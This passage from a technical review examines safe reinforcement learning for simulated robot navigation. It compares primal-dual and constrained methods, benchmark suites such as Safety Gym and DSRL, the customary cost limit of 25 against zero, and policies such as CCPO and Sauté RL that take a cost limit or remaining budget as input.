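If that is what they measured, a result of 0.999 in runs of 100 steps guarantees a whole-run safety of only 0.9. The true figure may be much higher. Paternain and colleagues note that the policy ends up safer than they demanded, which can happen because the faster version of their algorithm does not have to finish exactly at the limit. (Whether 500 runs could confirm a level of 0.999 is a separate statistical question.)

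### One level, five weights

All five obstacles have the same required level, and Paternain and colleagues do not report training at any other. The method instead adapts the weights, whose initial values contain no information about the map and which end up higher for the harder obstacles. The conclusion of the 2019 paper describes this more accurately than the abstract does: the method "dynamically adapts the cost of safety to the environment". A later revision keeps the abstract's broader wording.

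It would not have been difficult to test the broader claim by training the agent again at safety levels of 0.9 and 0.99 and checking whether its routes moved closer to the obstacles. But this would still have produced three separate policies rather than a single policy that adapts to a new level.

### Learning without restarts

Returning a real robot to its starting point 40,000 times is impractical, so in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) start their agent once, at (1, 8.5) on a similar map with round obstacles, and let it learn as it travels. They prove that updates made from wherever the agent is still point in a useful direction, provided that the places it later visits depend little on where it starts.

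The required safety level is 0.99, and the agent reaches the goal after about 750 steps. Its safety figure, the share of steps so far spent outside the obstacles, stays above 0.99 throughout. That allows up to seven steps inside obstacles in a 750-step run, and the agent does occasionally enter one. But under the paper's own definition of (1 − δ)-safety, a run with even one such step counts as unsafe.

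Most of the agent's caution seems to come from the starting multiplier, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues set to 20 to encourage safe exploration. The final multipliers in the 2019 experiment, which used the same form of reward and the same discount factor, were between 1.1 and 2.8. The multiplier would have stayed near 20 for the whole trip, so in effect the agent travelled under a fixed, heavy penalty. Each update uses two stretches of travel that average about 20 steps each, so the agent can make about 20 updates before it reaches the goal, and with a step size of 0.005, a typical update changes the multiplier by less than 0.1. A fixed penalty is a sensible way to keep a learner mostly safe, but the experiment is weak evidence that the multipliers adapt.

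### Counting fully safe runs

Chen and colleagues' safety figures are easier to interpret because their final evaluations count a run as safe only if every step is safe. They also train on the probability that every step in a run is safe, using a gradient formula that *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) had derived and tried on a navigation task.

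Their 2023 map again has five obstacles, but a single safety level of 0.95 covers all of them together. They run the training five times, for 250,000 episodes each, starting the multiplier at zero. Safety averaged over training settles at about 0.95, in line with the theory.

Two ways of estimating the gradient produce different multipliers, about 20 and about 10, for the same obstacles and required safety level. In theory, both should approach the same optimal multiplier. The multiplier from a training run therefore depends partly on the training method, not only on how hard an obstacle is to avoid. The 2019 ranking is less affected because it compares multipliers from the same run.

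Chen and colleagues also produce policies at several levels of safety by turning off the automatic adjustment and training separate policies with fixed weights between 10 and 50. They run each policy 500 times from random safe starting points and count the runs that stay safe throughout. Policies trained with heavier weights are safer but have lower returns.

But in this comparison the experimenters choose a weight, train a policy, and then measure its safety, rather than setting a required level in advance. In the experiments that do set a required level, it is always 0.95. The trade-off curve shows that policies on this map can be more or less careful, which is necessary for adaptation, but someone who wanted a safety level of exactly 0.97 would have to search for the right weight.

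A weight that works on one map may also be useless on another. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues use a single round obstacle with a radius of 2, runs of 100 steps instead of 20, and a much simpler policy with 16 adjustable numbers. They now try weights from 50 to 1,500. For policies trained on average safety instead of whole-run safety, they try weights from 40 to 250 on the first map and from 50 to 3,000 on the second.

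### Staying safe during training

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proposes a training method meant to give a safe policy whenever someone stops it. The algorithm restricts each update to changes that should keep the policy within its cost limit. The paper compares it with the primal-dual method and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that also restricts each update but uses approximations to save computation.

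There are again five obstacles, the goal is at (8, 8), and each run lasts 50 steps. One agent is a point that can move in any direction, and the other is a wheeled robot that can only drive forwards and turn by at most four degrees per step. The point agent starts with a hand-made policy that steers it away from the obstacles. The robot starts with a random policy, which is usually unsafe, so the robot experiments also test whether each method can recover from an unsafe starting policy.

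The table shows the average return at the end of training (closer to zero is better) and the share of policies during training that met the cost limit. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Method | Point agent: return | Point agent: safe policies | Wheeled robot: return | Wheeled robot: safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
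| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| New method | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

The primal-dual method depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. When the multiplier starts at zero, nearly all of the robot's policies break the limit. Starting it at 4 prevents most violations, but someone has to choose that value, and the method was meant to avoid choosing weights by hand.

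The new method and CPO are almost equally safe, but the new method earns a much higher return with the wheeled robot and a slightly higher one with the point agent. Its advantage over primal-dual training is harder to judge, because Mestres and colleagues run primal-dual training with a step size of 0.001 for both the policy and the multiplier, while the new method's steps can be as large as 0.5 for the point agent and 0.1 for the robot. Part of the difference in return may be due to primal-dual training learning more slowly.

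A "safe policy" in this table is also less safe than the term suggests. Each step inside an obstacle adds a cost close to 1, and each step outside subtracts a small amount, up to β, that grows with the distance from the nearest obstacle. If a policy meets the cost limit and later costs are not discounted, it avoids collisions with probability at least 1 − βT. For the point agent, β is 0.01 and T is 50, so the guaranteed probability is 0.5. For the robot, β is 0.05, and there is no guarantee. The actual collision rates could be far lower than these bounds allow, but the percentages count policies that meet the cost limit, not runs without a collision.

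Mestres and colleagues also vary the number of runs used for each update of the point agent. With 10 runs, fewer than 0.4% of policies break the limit, and with 400 none do. They suggest that their theoretical requirements on the number of runs may be stricter than necessary in this environment.

### What a small map leaves out

On maps like these, any extra distance comes from taking a safer path, and training takes little enough computation to repeat with a different weight or without one of the obstacles. A removal test like the one from 2019 would be hard to do on a real road.

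The risk is rather artificial, though. In the three later papers, which give the equations of motion, the agent's current position and action fully determine its next position. The only randomness comes from noise in the policy and, in some experiments, the starting point. Switching off the policy noise after training could therefore remove much of the risk. A real robot would still face uncertainty from other sources, such as a slippery floor.

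The agents also don't have to sense anything. They receive their exact coordinates, and one version of Chen's training method uses the exact distance to every obstacle. A robot with a camera would have to estimate its position and these distances, and its estimates could be wrong.

The navigation tasks also lack momentum. The point agents can reverse direction in a single step, and the wheeled robot turns slowly but can stop at once. Chen and colleagues include momentum in a separate simulation of a lunar lander, whose engines change its velocity instead of moving it directly. The lander must have at least a 95% probability of keeping its speed below 0.9 for the whole run. Averaged over ten training runs, this probability is 84.3% for policies trained without the requirement, 89.0% for policies trained on average safety, and 93.3% and 95.3% for Chen and colleagues' two methods for whole-run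 safety. Only one of the three constrained methods therefore reaches the required level.

Finally, the obstacles never move, and each policy works only on the map where it trained, because the state does not include the obstacles. If someone moved the rectangle two units to the left, the agent would still follow the old arrows until it was retrained, even if they now led through the rectangle.

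## Shared navigation benchmarks and how they score safety

Each of the obstacle-field experiments uses its own map and safety measure, which makes methods hard to compare across papers. Ray, Achiam and Amodei made this complaint about the whole field in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and built Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks with common rules. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

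### The main suites

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point moves on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of marked positions, in Button it presses a series of highlighted buttons, and in Push it moves a box to a series of targets. Level 0 of each task has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a policy must react to the dangers it senses and can't rely on a memorised route, as it could on the fixed maps.

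*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the outdated software beneath Safety Gym and added more robots, camera-based tasks and a library of 16 training algorithms. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) is a separate suite built on a free physics engine. Its four robots are a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". Its tasks include Reach, which closely resembles Goal, and Gather, in which the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. *GUARD* (2023) also extends Safety Gym, so that researchers can add new algorithms and tasks as the field changes.

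Offline learning research mostly needs recordings. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a collection of them called DSRL, which covers 38 tasks according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, a driving simulator with varied roads and moving traffic. The program that drove the recorded cars was set to different levels of aggressiveness to produce both careful and reckless driving. Some recordings combine high reward with low cost only because the random layout happened to be favorable. A policy that imitates them could learn a route that is safe only when nothing is in the way.

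### Point Goal in detail

In Point Goal, the policy receives 60 numbers at every step. Twelve come from sensors on the robot that measure acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic field. The other 48 come from three simulated lidars, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vases (small fragile blocks). According to the task's documentation, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, each lidar covers 16 directions and has a range of three units. By default, the simulator calculates the readings from the objects' known positions, not from reflected laser light as a real lidar does, so it never misses a hazard and no object hides another. The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning.

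Level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, which the robot may hit without penalty. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and hitting a vase counts as unsafe. The hazards are circles on the floor with no physical effect.

The reward at each step is

rₜ = k(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)

where Dₜ is the distance to the goal and k is a scaling factor. The robot gets a bonus when it arrives, and a new goal then appears somewhere else. Moving away from the goal loses exactly as much as moving back earns, so a detour round a hazard does not reduce the reward for that trip. It only takes time, and the robot has 1,000 steps in which to complete as many trips as it can. Every step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1. The episode continues after a violation, so a robot that has just driven through a hazard can go on collecting reward.

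### Circle and Run

Goal, Button and Push all give the robot somewhere to go, or something to fetch or press. Circle does not. Its reward is

r = v · (−y, x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − ρ|)

where (x, y) is the robot's position, v its velocity and ρ the radius of a circle drawn on the floor. The robot earns most by driving fast along the circle. It pays a cost of 1 for each step on which |x| exceeds a fixed bound, and the circle extends past that bound on both sides. Ray and colleagues included Circle in their software only as a task for finding bugs, and left it out of the benchmark itself.

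In the Bullet version of Run, the robot runs down an avenue between two boundaries. It can cross them without a collision, but it incurs a cost when it crosses one or exceeds a speed threshold.

Circle and Run are good tests of whether a policy stays safe when unsafe behavior would earn more reward. They require little navigation, because the forbidden area is a simple strip rather than newly scattered obstacles. Yet Ji and colleagues list Circle under "Safety Navigation", where it makes up five of the 20 level 1 tasks in their main comparison. A method can therefore have a good average score over such a list even if it is poor at finding a way between hazards.

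### The limit of 25

Safety Gym does not come with a safety requirement. Ray and colleagues state that the human designer of a system should choose the threshold. For their own experiments, they set the cost limit to 25 for every robot and task, without deriving it from any real safety standard. Ji and colleagues used the same limit throughout their comparison, and it has become customary.

With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and 1,000 steps per episode, the limit allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5% of the time on average. The robot could spend 25 steps inside a hazard in every episode, or spend one entire episode in 40 inside a hazard and avoid hazards completely in the other 39.

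The reduction in unsafe steps needed to meet a limit of 25 depends on the task. Ji and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a standard algorithm that does not take unsafe steps into account. In Point Goal, PPO's policy averages 48 unsafe steps at level 1 and 159 at level 2, so meeting the limit requires reductions of about half and 84%, respectively. In Car Button at level 1, the average is 399 and the required reduction is 94%. Doggo Push at level 1 requires a reduction of only 24%.

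The amount of unsafe time a cost limit allows also depends on episode length. Gronauer uses a limit of 25 for all the Circle and Run tasks, but the ball's episodes last only 250 steps, so the ball may be unsafe 10% of the time. The limit for Gather is much stricter, at 0.2. If each bomb hit adds 1 to the cost, at least 80% of runs must avoid every bomb. Gather is therefore one of the few benchmark tasks whose usual cost limit implies a minimum share of completely safe runs.

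### Normalised scores

Researchers divide the measured cost by the limit to compare results across tasks. A normalised cost of 0.9 means that the policy's average cost was 90% of the limit, and a value above 1 means that it exceeded the limit. Ji and colleagues also divide each method's reward by that of PPO. The table gives some of their results for Point Goal at level 1. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian are primal-dual methods built on the standard algorithms TRPO and PPO. The last column shows the cost divided by the reward.

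| Method | Reward | Cost | Normalised reward | Normalised cost | Unsafe steps per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 26.3 | 48.2 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.8 |
| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 37.6 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 3.0 |

Ray and colleagues rank every policy that exceeds the limit on unsafe steps below every policy that meets it. This places TRPO-Lagrangian above CPO, although CPO earns more reward and exceeds an arbitrary limit by less than three steps. The last column matters because a robot can also take fewer unsafe steps by travelling less. PPO-Lagrangian takes fewer unsafe steps than plain PPO, but more relative to the progress it makes.

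Normalised reward can exceed 1. On Point Push at level 1, the constrained method RCPO scores 5.30, and on Point Circle several constrained methods score about 1.7. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so PPO must have learned those tasks badly.

The scores also depend heavily on software. Ji and colleagues ran CPO from three code libraries on Point Goal, with the same limit, and got normalised costs of 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05. CPO did much better in Gronauer's tests, meeting the limit on 13 of the 16 Bullet tasks. Gronauer attributes this partly to reducing the random noise in the policy towards the end of training. Gronauer also found that no single group of training settings worked for all tasks, and so searched for the best settings on each one. A benchmark paper's finding that CPO is unsafe may therefore apply only to the implementation and settings it tested.

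DSRL uses the same normalised cost but a different scale for reward:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the policy's return, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns among the recorded episodes. A score of 1 means the policy's return equals the highest recorded return, however dangerous that episode was.

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard DSRL procedure, which tests each method at three cost limits and with three random seeds. *FAWAC* (2024) uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 for the Bullet tasks. This comes closer to testing adaptation than a single limit of 25 does, but DSRL then averages the normalised costs over the three limits. A policy that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 17 would have normalised costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43. Their average is 0.99, so the policy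 would count as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. Ray and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the excess over the limit, so costs below the limit in one place cannot offset a violation in another. Reporting results separately for each limit would be better still.

More recent work sometimes sets tighter limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the Bullet and MetaDrive tasks. It trains its policies to keep every state safe but acknowledges that the standard DSRL score covers only the average cost per episode.

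Most of these comparisons concern the finished policy. Ray and colleagues also wanted researchers to report the average cost over all of training, because a real robot would do damage while it learned. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only the final reward and final cost. That is reasonable if all training takes place in a simulator, which Gronauer explicitly assumes.

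### What the cost signal leaves out

Hazards in Safety Gym are painted circles that the robot can cross without being slowed, damaged or thrown off course. The direct route is therefore always open, which makes the trade-off between speed and safety easy to see. But it also leaves out one reason a real robot has to avoid a hazard such as a wet floor, where it might lose control and be unable to finish the trip. Safety Gym also has solid pillars, vases that move when the robot hits them, and moving objects called gremlins, but Point Goal at level 1 relies entirely on the painted circles.

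Ray and colleagues also treat all harms alike. In their experiments, the cost is 1 on any step where the robot enters a hazard, presses the wrong button, hits a gremlin or has any other unsafe interaction, even if two of these happen at once. But the software also supplies a separate cost for each kind of danger, so a researcher could set a limit for each.

Because the cost counts steps, it can reward riskier behaviour. If the robot from the first example drove through the wet patch at one metre per second instead of half a metre per second, it would spend 10 steps there instead of 20. This would halve its cost, although driving faster on a slippery floor is more dangerous. Likewise, a violent collision that lasts one step adds less cost than slowly clipping the edge of a hazard.

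The simulator also detects every violation as it occurs and reports it to the training algorithm. A real robot would need a detector for this. If the detector missed one unsafe step in five, a policy with a measured cost of 25 would have a true cost of about 31, and training could not correct the difference.

The benchmarks are still useful for comparing algorithms, since every algorithm faces the same simplifications. But those simplifications limit what a robot's owner can learn from a normalised cost of 0.9. Ji and colleagues warn that results may not transfer well to complex real applications, and that their constraints leave out many concerns that arise when people and machines work together.

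### Should the limit be zero?

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to limits such as 25. They accept a positive limit for gradual harms such as wear or battery use, but argue that if a unit of cost stands for a collision with a person, the only sensible limit is zero. They also argue that a positive limit mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. They estimate that learning needs an allowance of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on Circle.

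Existing methods have trouble with a cost limit of zero. In a primal-dual method, the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease because the cost cannot be below zero, so the policy may become too cautious around hazards to complete its task. CPO ignores reward while its policy is unsafe and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. A robot trained this way may learn to avoid the half of the room with the wet patch before it learns to go around the patch, and then never return to that half.

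At each update, SB-TRPO calculates one policy change that would increase reward the most and another that would reduce cost the most, with the same cap on how far the policy may move. It then mixes the two, giving the cost-reducing change just enough weight to achieve a chosen fraction of the largest possible reduction. Wagner and colleagues call this fraction the safety bias and set it to 0.75. Suppose the reward-increasing change would raise the cost by 2 and the cost-reducing change would lower it by 10. The mixture must lower the cost by 7.5, so the cost-reducing change gets a weight of (2 + 7.5)/(2 + 10), or about 0.79. With a safety bias of 1, the method reduces to CPO.

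Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of the algorithm reaches the lowest possible cost. If the safety bias is below 1, it also achieves the best reward available at that cost. The proof does not cover their experiments, because the navigation tasks are continuous and the practical algorithm is an approximation.

Normalised cost is undefined at a limit of zero, because it would require dividing by zero. The paper instead reports the share of episodes with no violations, as an estimate of whole-run safety. The table shows results for Point Goal at level 2, averaged over five training runs, with a cost target of zero for every method. CUP and C-TRPO are two further constrained methods.

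| Method | Reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

Four of the five methods would pass the customary limit of 25. SB-TRPO would pass easily, with an average cost of 18 (0.72 when normalised), although about one episode in three contains a violation. Those episodes must therefore average more than 50 unsafe steps each. This is the clearest evidence in the benchmark literature that a method can have a good cost score and still violate safety in many episodes.

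The two safest methods have negative rewards, so their robots moved away from the goal more than towards it. Even these methods had a violation in more than a tenth of episodes. SB-TRPO makes some progress towards the goal, but its reward of 2.4 is less than a tenth of the 26.4 that Ji and colleagues report for unconstrained PPO on the same task. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO avoids violations in 99% of episodes, which illustrates how much easier it is to stay within a fixed boundary than to find a way through scattered hazards.

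Wagner and colleagues blame the remaining violations partly on the cost signal, which is zero until the robot touches something and so gives no warning of near misses. Their figures also come from episodes collected during training, when the policy still acts with some randomness. Without that randomness the same policies might do better, as Gronauer's experience with CPO suggests.

To test a relaxed limit, they retrained four of the older methods with a limit of 15. The results only partly support their conclusion that relaxed limits sacrifice safety for little reward. On the Swimmer task, which has a speed limit, the methods do become almost useless, with violations in nearly every episode. On Car Circle, CPO's share of clean episodes falls from 99% to 54%, but its "safe reward", which counts any episode with a violation as zero, rises from about 1 to 8.3. On Point Goal, C-TRPO's safe reward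 rises from −2.2 to 1.2, with 66% of episodes clean. SB-TRPO's figures are 1.6 and 68%, so most of its advantage over C-TRPO on this task disappears once the relaxed limit gives C-TRPO some room to learn.

This supports using a relaxed limit in training, even when the real aim is zero. A relaxed limit also makes comparisons more informative. When every method must reach zero, many fail in the same way because their policies stop attempting the task. A limit of 25 shows how much reward each method loses in exchange for safety. The best argument for zero concerns what the score means to someone who has to live with the robot. Papers could satisfy both sides by keeping the adjustable limit and also reporting the share of episodes without violations, which requires no extra simulation.

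A benchmark for adjustable safety needs to test policies at several limits. Testing a policy at only one limit, whether zero or 25, cannot show whether it responds to a change in the requirement. SB-TRPO does not accept a positive limit. Its safety bias shifts the balance between reward and safety, but a user has to choose it before training, and it does not correspond to a particular safety level. With the bias at 0.75, SB-TRPO avoids violations in 68% of Point Goal episodes, while a variant that estimates the value of actions differently avoids them in 51%.

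Ray and colleagues suggested testing adaptation by training an agent on level 1 of a task, then moving it to level 2 to see how quickly it adjusts to the new safety requirements. This changes the number and kind of dangers but can leave the cost limit unchanged, and it lets the agent retrain, so it does not test whether a finished policy responds to a new limit.

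## Policies trained online to take a cost limit as input

Ordinary constrained training uses the cost limit only to update the Lagrange multiplier. The policy does not take the limit as input, so an operator cannot change the limit after training.

Training a policy for a single cost limit can bring its average cost close to that limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian policies trained for a limit of 20 had average costs of 20.7 on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, 19.8 on Push and 18.5 on Button. But a limit of 20 leaves little room to do the Push and Button tasks, and the policies earned rewards of only 1.8 and 2.6 on them, compared with 23.5 on Goal. Someone who discovers this after training has to train again with a looser limit.

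### Switching, blending and adding an input

An obvious way to handle different cost limits is to train a separate policy for each one and switch between them. This is reliable but takes a lot of training, and an operator who asks for a limit of 33 may not have a policy trained for it.

Yao and colleagues test two cheaper remedies. One is to blend the actions of the two policies whose training limits, ε₁ and ε₂, are closest to the requested limit ε. The weights are

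w₁ = (ε₂ − ε)/(ε₂ − ε₁) and w₂ = (ε − ε₁)/(ε₂ − ε₁)

For a cost limit of 30, the commands of the policies trained for limits of 20 and 40 each get a weight of 0.5. For a limit of 70, the commands of the policies trained for 40 and 60 get weights of −0.5 and 1.5, which extrapolates beyond the trained range. The idea of combining commands this way comes from control theory, where the safety part of a command can be proportional to the desired caution. But if one policy passes a wet patch on the left and the other passes it on the right, the average of their commands leads straight through it.

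Tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose one policy for the whole run would avoid this, but half of the runs would then have a cost of about 40.

The other remedy is to add the limit to the state and leave the training algorithm unchanged. The network then has to learn from experience what the limit means, and it has very few examples if training uses only three limits.

### How CCPO works

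Yao and colleagues propose Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO). A few policies, each with its own cost limit, collect experience. CCPO uses their data to estimate how reward and cost depend on the limit, then infers what the policy should do at limits in between. A different method, in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), has the same initials.

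The estimates are Q-values. Q_r(s, a | ε) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy for limit ε, and Q_c is the same for cost. CCPO writes each of them as a product:

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

Here ψ is a list of M numbers that describe the state and action, and z is a list of M weights that depend only on the limit. Reward and cost each have their own ψ and z. Data from every limit helps to train ψ, and only z has to be extended to new limits. If an action has a predicted cost of 12 at a limit of 20 and 26 at a limit of 40, and z changes linearly with the limit, the predicted cost at a limit of 30 is 19. A curved relationship needs more training limits, and three limits can determine at most a parabola.

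For any limit, CCPO can then calculate a target policy q, an improved version of the current policy π:

q(a | s, ε) ∝ π(a | s, ε) · exp[(Q_r(s, a | ε) − λ Q_c(s, a | ε)) / η]

An action becomes more likely if it has a high expected reward and less likely if it has a high expected cost. The multiplier λ is the price of cost, and η controls how sharply the target favours the best actions. Both come from a minimisation with only two unknowns:

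minimise λε + ηκ + η E_s[log E_a exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η)] over λ, η ≥ 0

where κ limits how far the target may move from the current policy. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Solving it for another limit takes some computation but no new experience.

Suppose the robot in the room currently drives through the patch half the time and goes round it half the time. Without discounting, driving through has a Q_r of −200 and a Q_c of 20, and going round has −210 and 0. For a limit of 10, λ is 0.5, the two routes tie, and the target keeps the even split. If η stays at 2, a limit of 5 gives λ ≈ 0.61 and a 25% chance of driving through, while a limit of 15 gives λ ≈ 0.39 and a 75% chance. Ordinary primal-dual training switched back and forth between the two routes on this problem, but here each limit has its own stable mixture of them.

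The last step is supervised learning. The policy network takes the state and the limit as inputs, and training makes the target's actions more likely, averaged over a set of sampled limits:

maximise the average over εᵢ of E_{a∼q}[log π_θ(a | s, εᵢ)]

A further constraint keeps the network from changing too much in one update. The sampled limits can include ones at which no policy ever collected data. Yao and colleagues call these limits "unseen", though the network may still have trained on calculated targets for them. This usefully reduces the data that must be collected, but it is a weaker test than giving a frozen network a limit that played no part in training.

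### The bound on violations

Yao and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − α, the average cost at any limit in the chosen range exceeds that limit by at most

u · B(p) · σ K √M / N^β(p)

N is the number of limits used to collect data, K is the largest size of the cost features, and u is a constant set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). B and β depend on p, the degree of the polynomial that describes how z changes with the limit. More training limits tighten the bound. If β were 1, going from three limits to six would halve it.

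The proof assumes that the true Q-values split exactly into ψ and z, that z is a polynomial plus normally distributed error with a standard deviation of at most σ, and that the training limits divide the range evenly. The first two assumptions are hard to check for a particular robot. A low-degree polynomial would poorly fit a sharp change at one limit, such as the point where a shortcut first falls within the limit. The bound also has no term for how much experience is collected or how closely the network copies its targets. Since nobody knows σ or K in advance, the formula gives stronger support for expecting extra training limits to help than for expecting a given robot to stay within, say, two units of its limit.

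### Trained at three limits, tested at thirteen

Yao and colleagues collect training data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then test each method at limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. They train each method five times and run 50 test episodes per training run. The tasks are Circle and Run from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which require little navigation.

The table gives the average violation, max(0, cost − limit), over all the test limits. This measure avoids the flaw of averaging normalised costs. SAC and DDPG are standard algorithms, modified here to take the limit as part of the state. The blended methods combine policies that were each trained for a single limit.

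| Task | CCPO | SAC with limit as input | DDPG with limit as input | Blended PPO | Blended TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO has the smallest violations on four of the five tasks, often by a wide margin. On Drone Run, blended TRPO exceeds the cost limit by 48 on average and by 60 at unseen limits, so blending can fail badly on a robot with complicated dynamics.

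On Ant Run, by contrast, blended TRPO is safer than CCPO. It exceeds the limit by 0.22 on average, against 3.13 for CCPO, and by 0.03 against 3.25 at the unseen limits. Its reward is about 5% lower overall. Yao and colleagues rank methods by safety first, so blended TRPO ranks first on this task by their rule, although their text says that all the baselines generalise poorly on it. On Drone Circle, blended PPO also violates less than CCPO at the unseen limits (0.21 against 0.47), but it earns only about half as much reward there.

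(The published averages do not quite fit the list of test limits. On Drone Run, CCPO's average violation is 0.33 at the unseen limits. If ten of the thirteen limits were unseen, the overall average would be at least 0.25, but the table has 0.23. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.)

Doubling the number of training limits from three to six (20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70) lowers blended TRPO's average violation over the four Circle and Drone tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, still far above the 0.7 that CCPO achieves with three. When Yao and colleagues remove the factored Q-values from CCPO, its violation on Drone Circle rises from 0.32 to 8.67. Removing the conditioned policy step instead raises it to 2.36. The factored Q-values therefore seem to contribute more to safety on that task, though on Ball Circle removing them reduces reward somewhat and hardly affects safety.

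The comparison somewhat disadvantages the policies that take the limit as an extra input, because they train at only three limits, while CCPO's supervised step can use many. In a simulator, a new limit could easily be drawn at random for every episode, but the main comparison has no baseline trained this way. It therefore does not show how much of CCPO's advantage would remain if experience were easy to collect. CCPO also needs more computation than primal-dual training, because it repeatedly solves the minimisation for λ and η.

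A small average violation also doesn't prove that a policy adapts to the limit. A policy that ignored the limit and always had a cost of 9 would have zero violation at every limit from 10 to 70. The plots of reward and cost against the limit are better evidence, and Yao and colleagues describe CCPO's curves as changing smoothly. The slope of those curves matters as much to an operator as the violations, because a looser limit is only worth granting if the robot uses it.

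### A budget that shrinks during the run

CCPO's limit input stays the same throughout a run. If a robot with a limit of 25 has already used 24, its input is still 25. In Sauté RL, the earlier method of Sootla and colleagues, the input is the remaining budget z:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

Here d is the limit, c is the safety cost and γ is its discount factor. In the experiments γ is 1, so the rule reduces to subtraction. The penalty for exceeding the limit is infinite in theory, which rules out any policy that might exceed it, but the experiments use a finite penalty, 200 in most of the double-pendulum tests. Very large penalties such as 100,000 led to more runs over the limit, probably for numerical reasons.

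The limit is only the starting value of z, so a user can change it after training. Training with a budget of 60 includes situations with 40 left, which arise whenever the policy uses 20, but none with 80 left. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80, apparently on the double pendulum and not on a navigation task. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those budgets, but some runs exceeded the budget. Policies trained with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably.

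They also checked whether the policy uses this input. On the double pendulum, removing the budget from the state while keeping the penalty produced a policy that left much of its budget unused and performed worse. On a simpler pendulum task, removing it made little difference, because every run started from nearly the same position and used its budget in the same way.

The navigation evidence for Sauté RL comes from a Safety Gym test with a single budget of 20. Sauté RL exceeded the budget in only a few runs, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian did so regularly. Most Sauté RL runs earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but in a few the robot gave up progress to stay safe. Because the test used only one budget, it supports the claim that Sauté RL limits the cost of each run but doesn't show that the limit can be changed. Brahmanage and Kumar show that tracking a budget also works with recorded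 data.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) addresses this by starting with a policy known to be safe. While the learning policy controls the robot, the program tracks the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would add. The safe policy takes over for the rest of the episode when that is needed to stay within the budget. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to train a single policy that works for any limit between zero and the length of the episode, and to keep it safe with high probability during both learning and operation.

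### Turning the budget into a limit on each action

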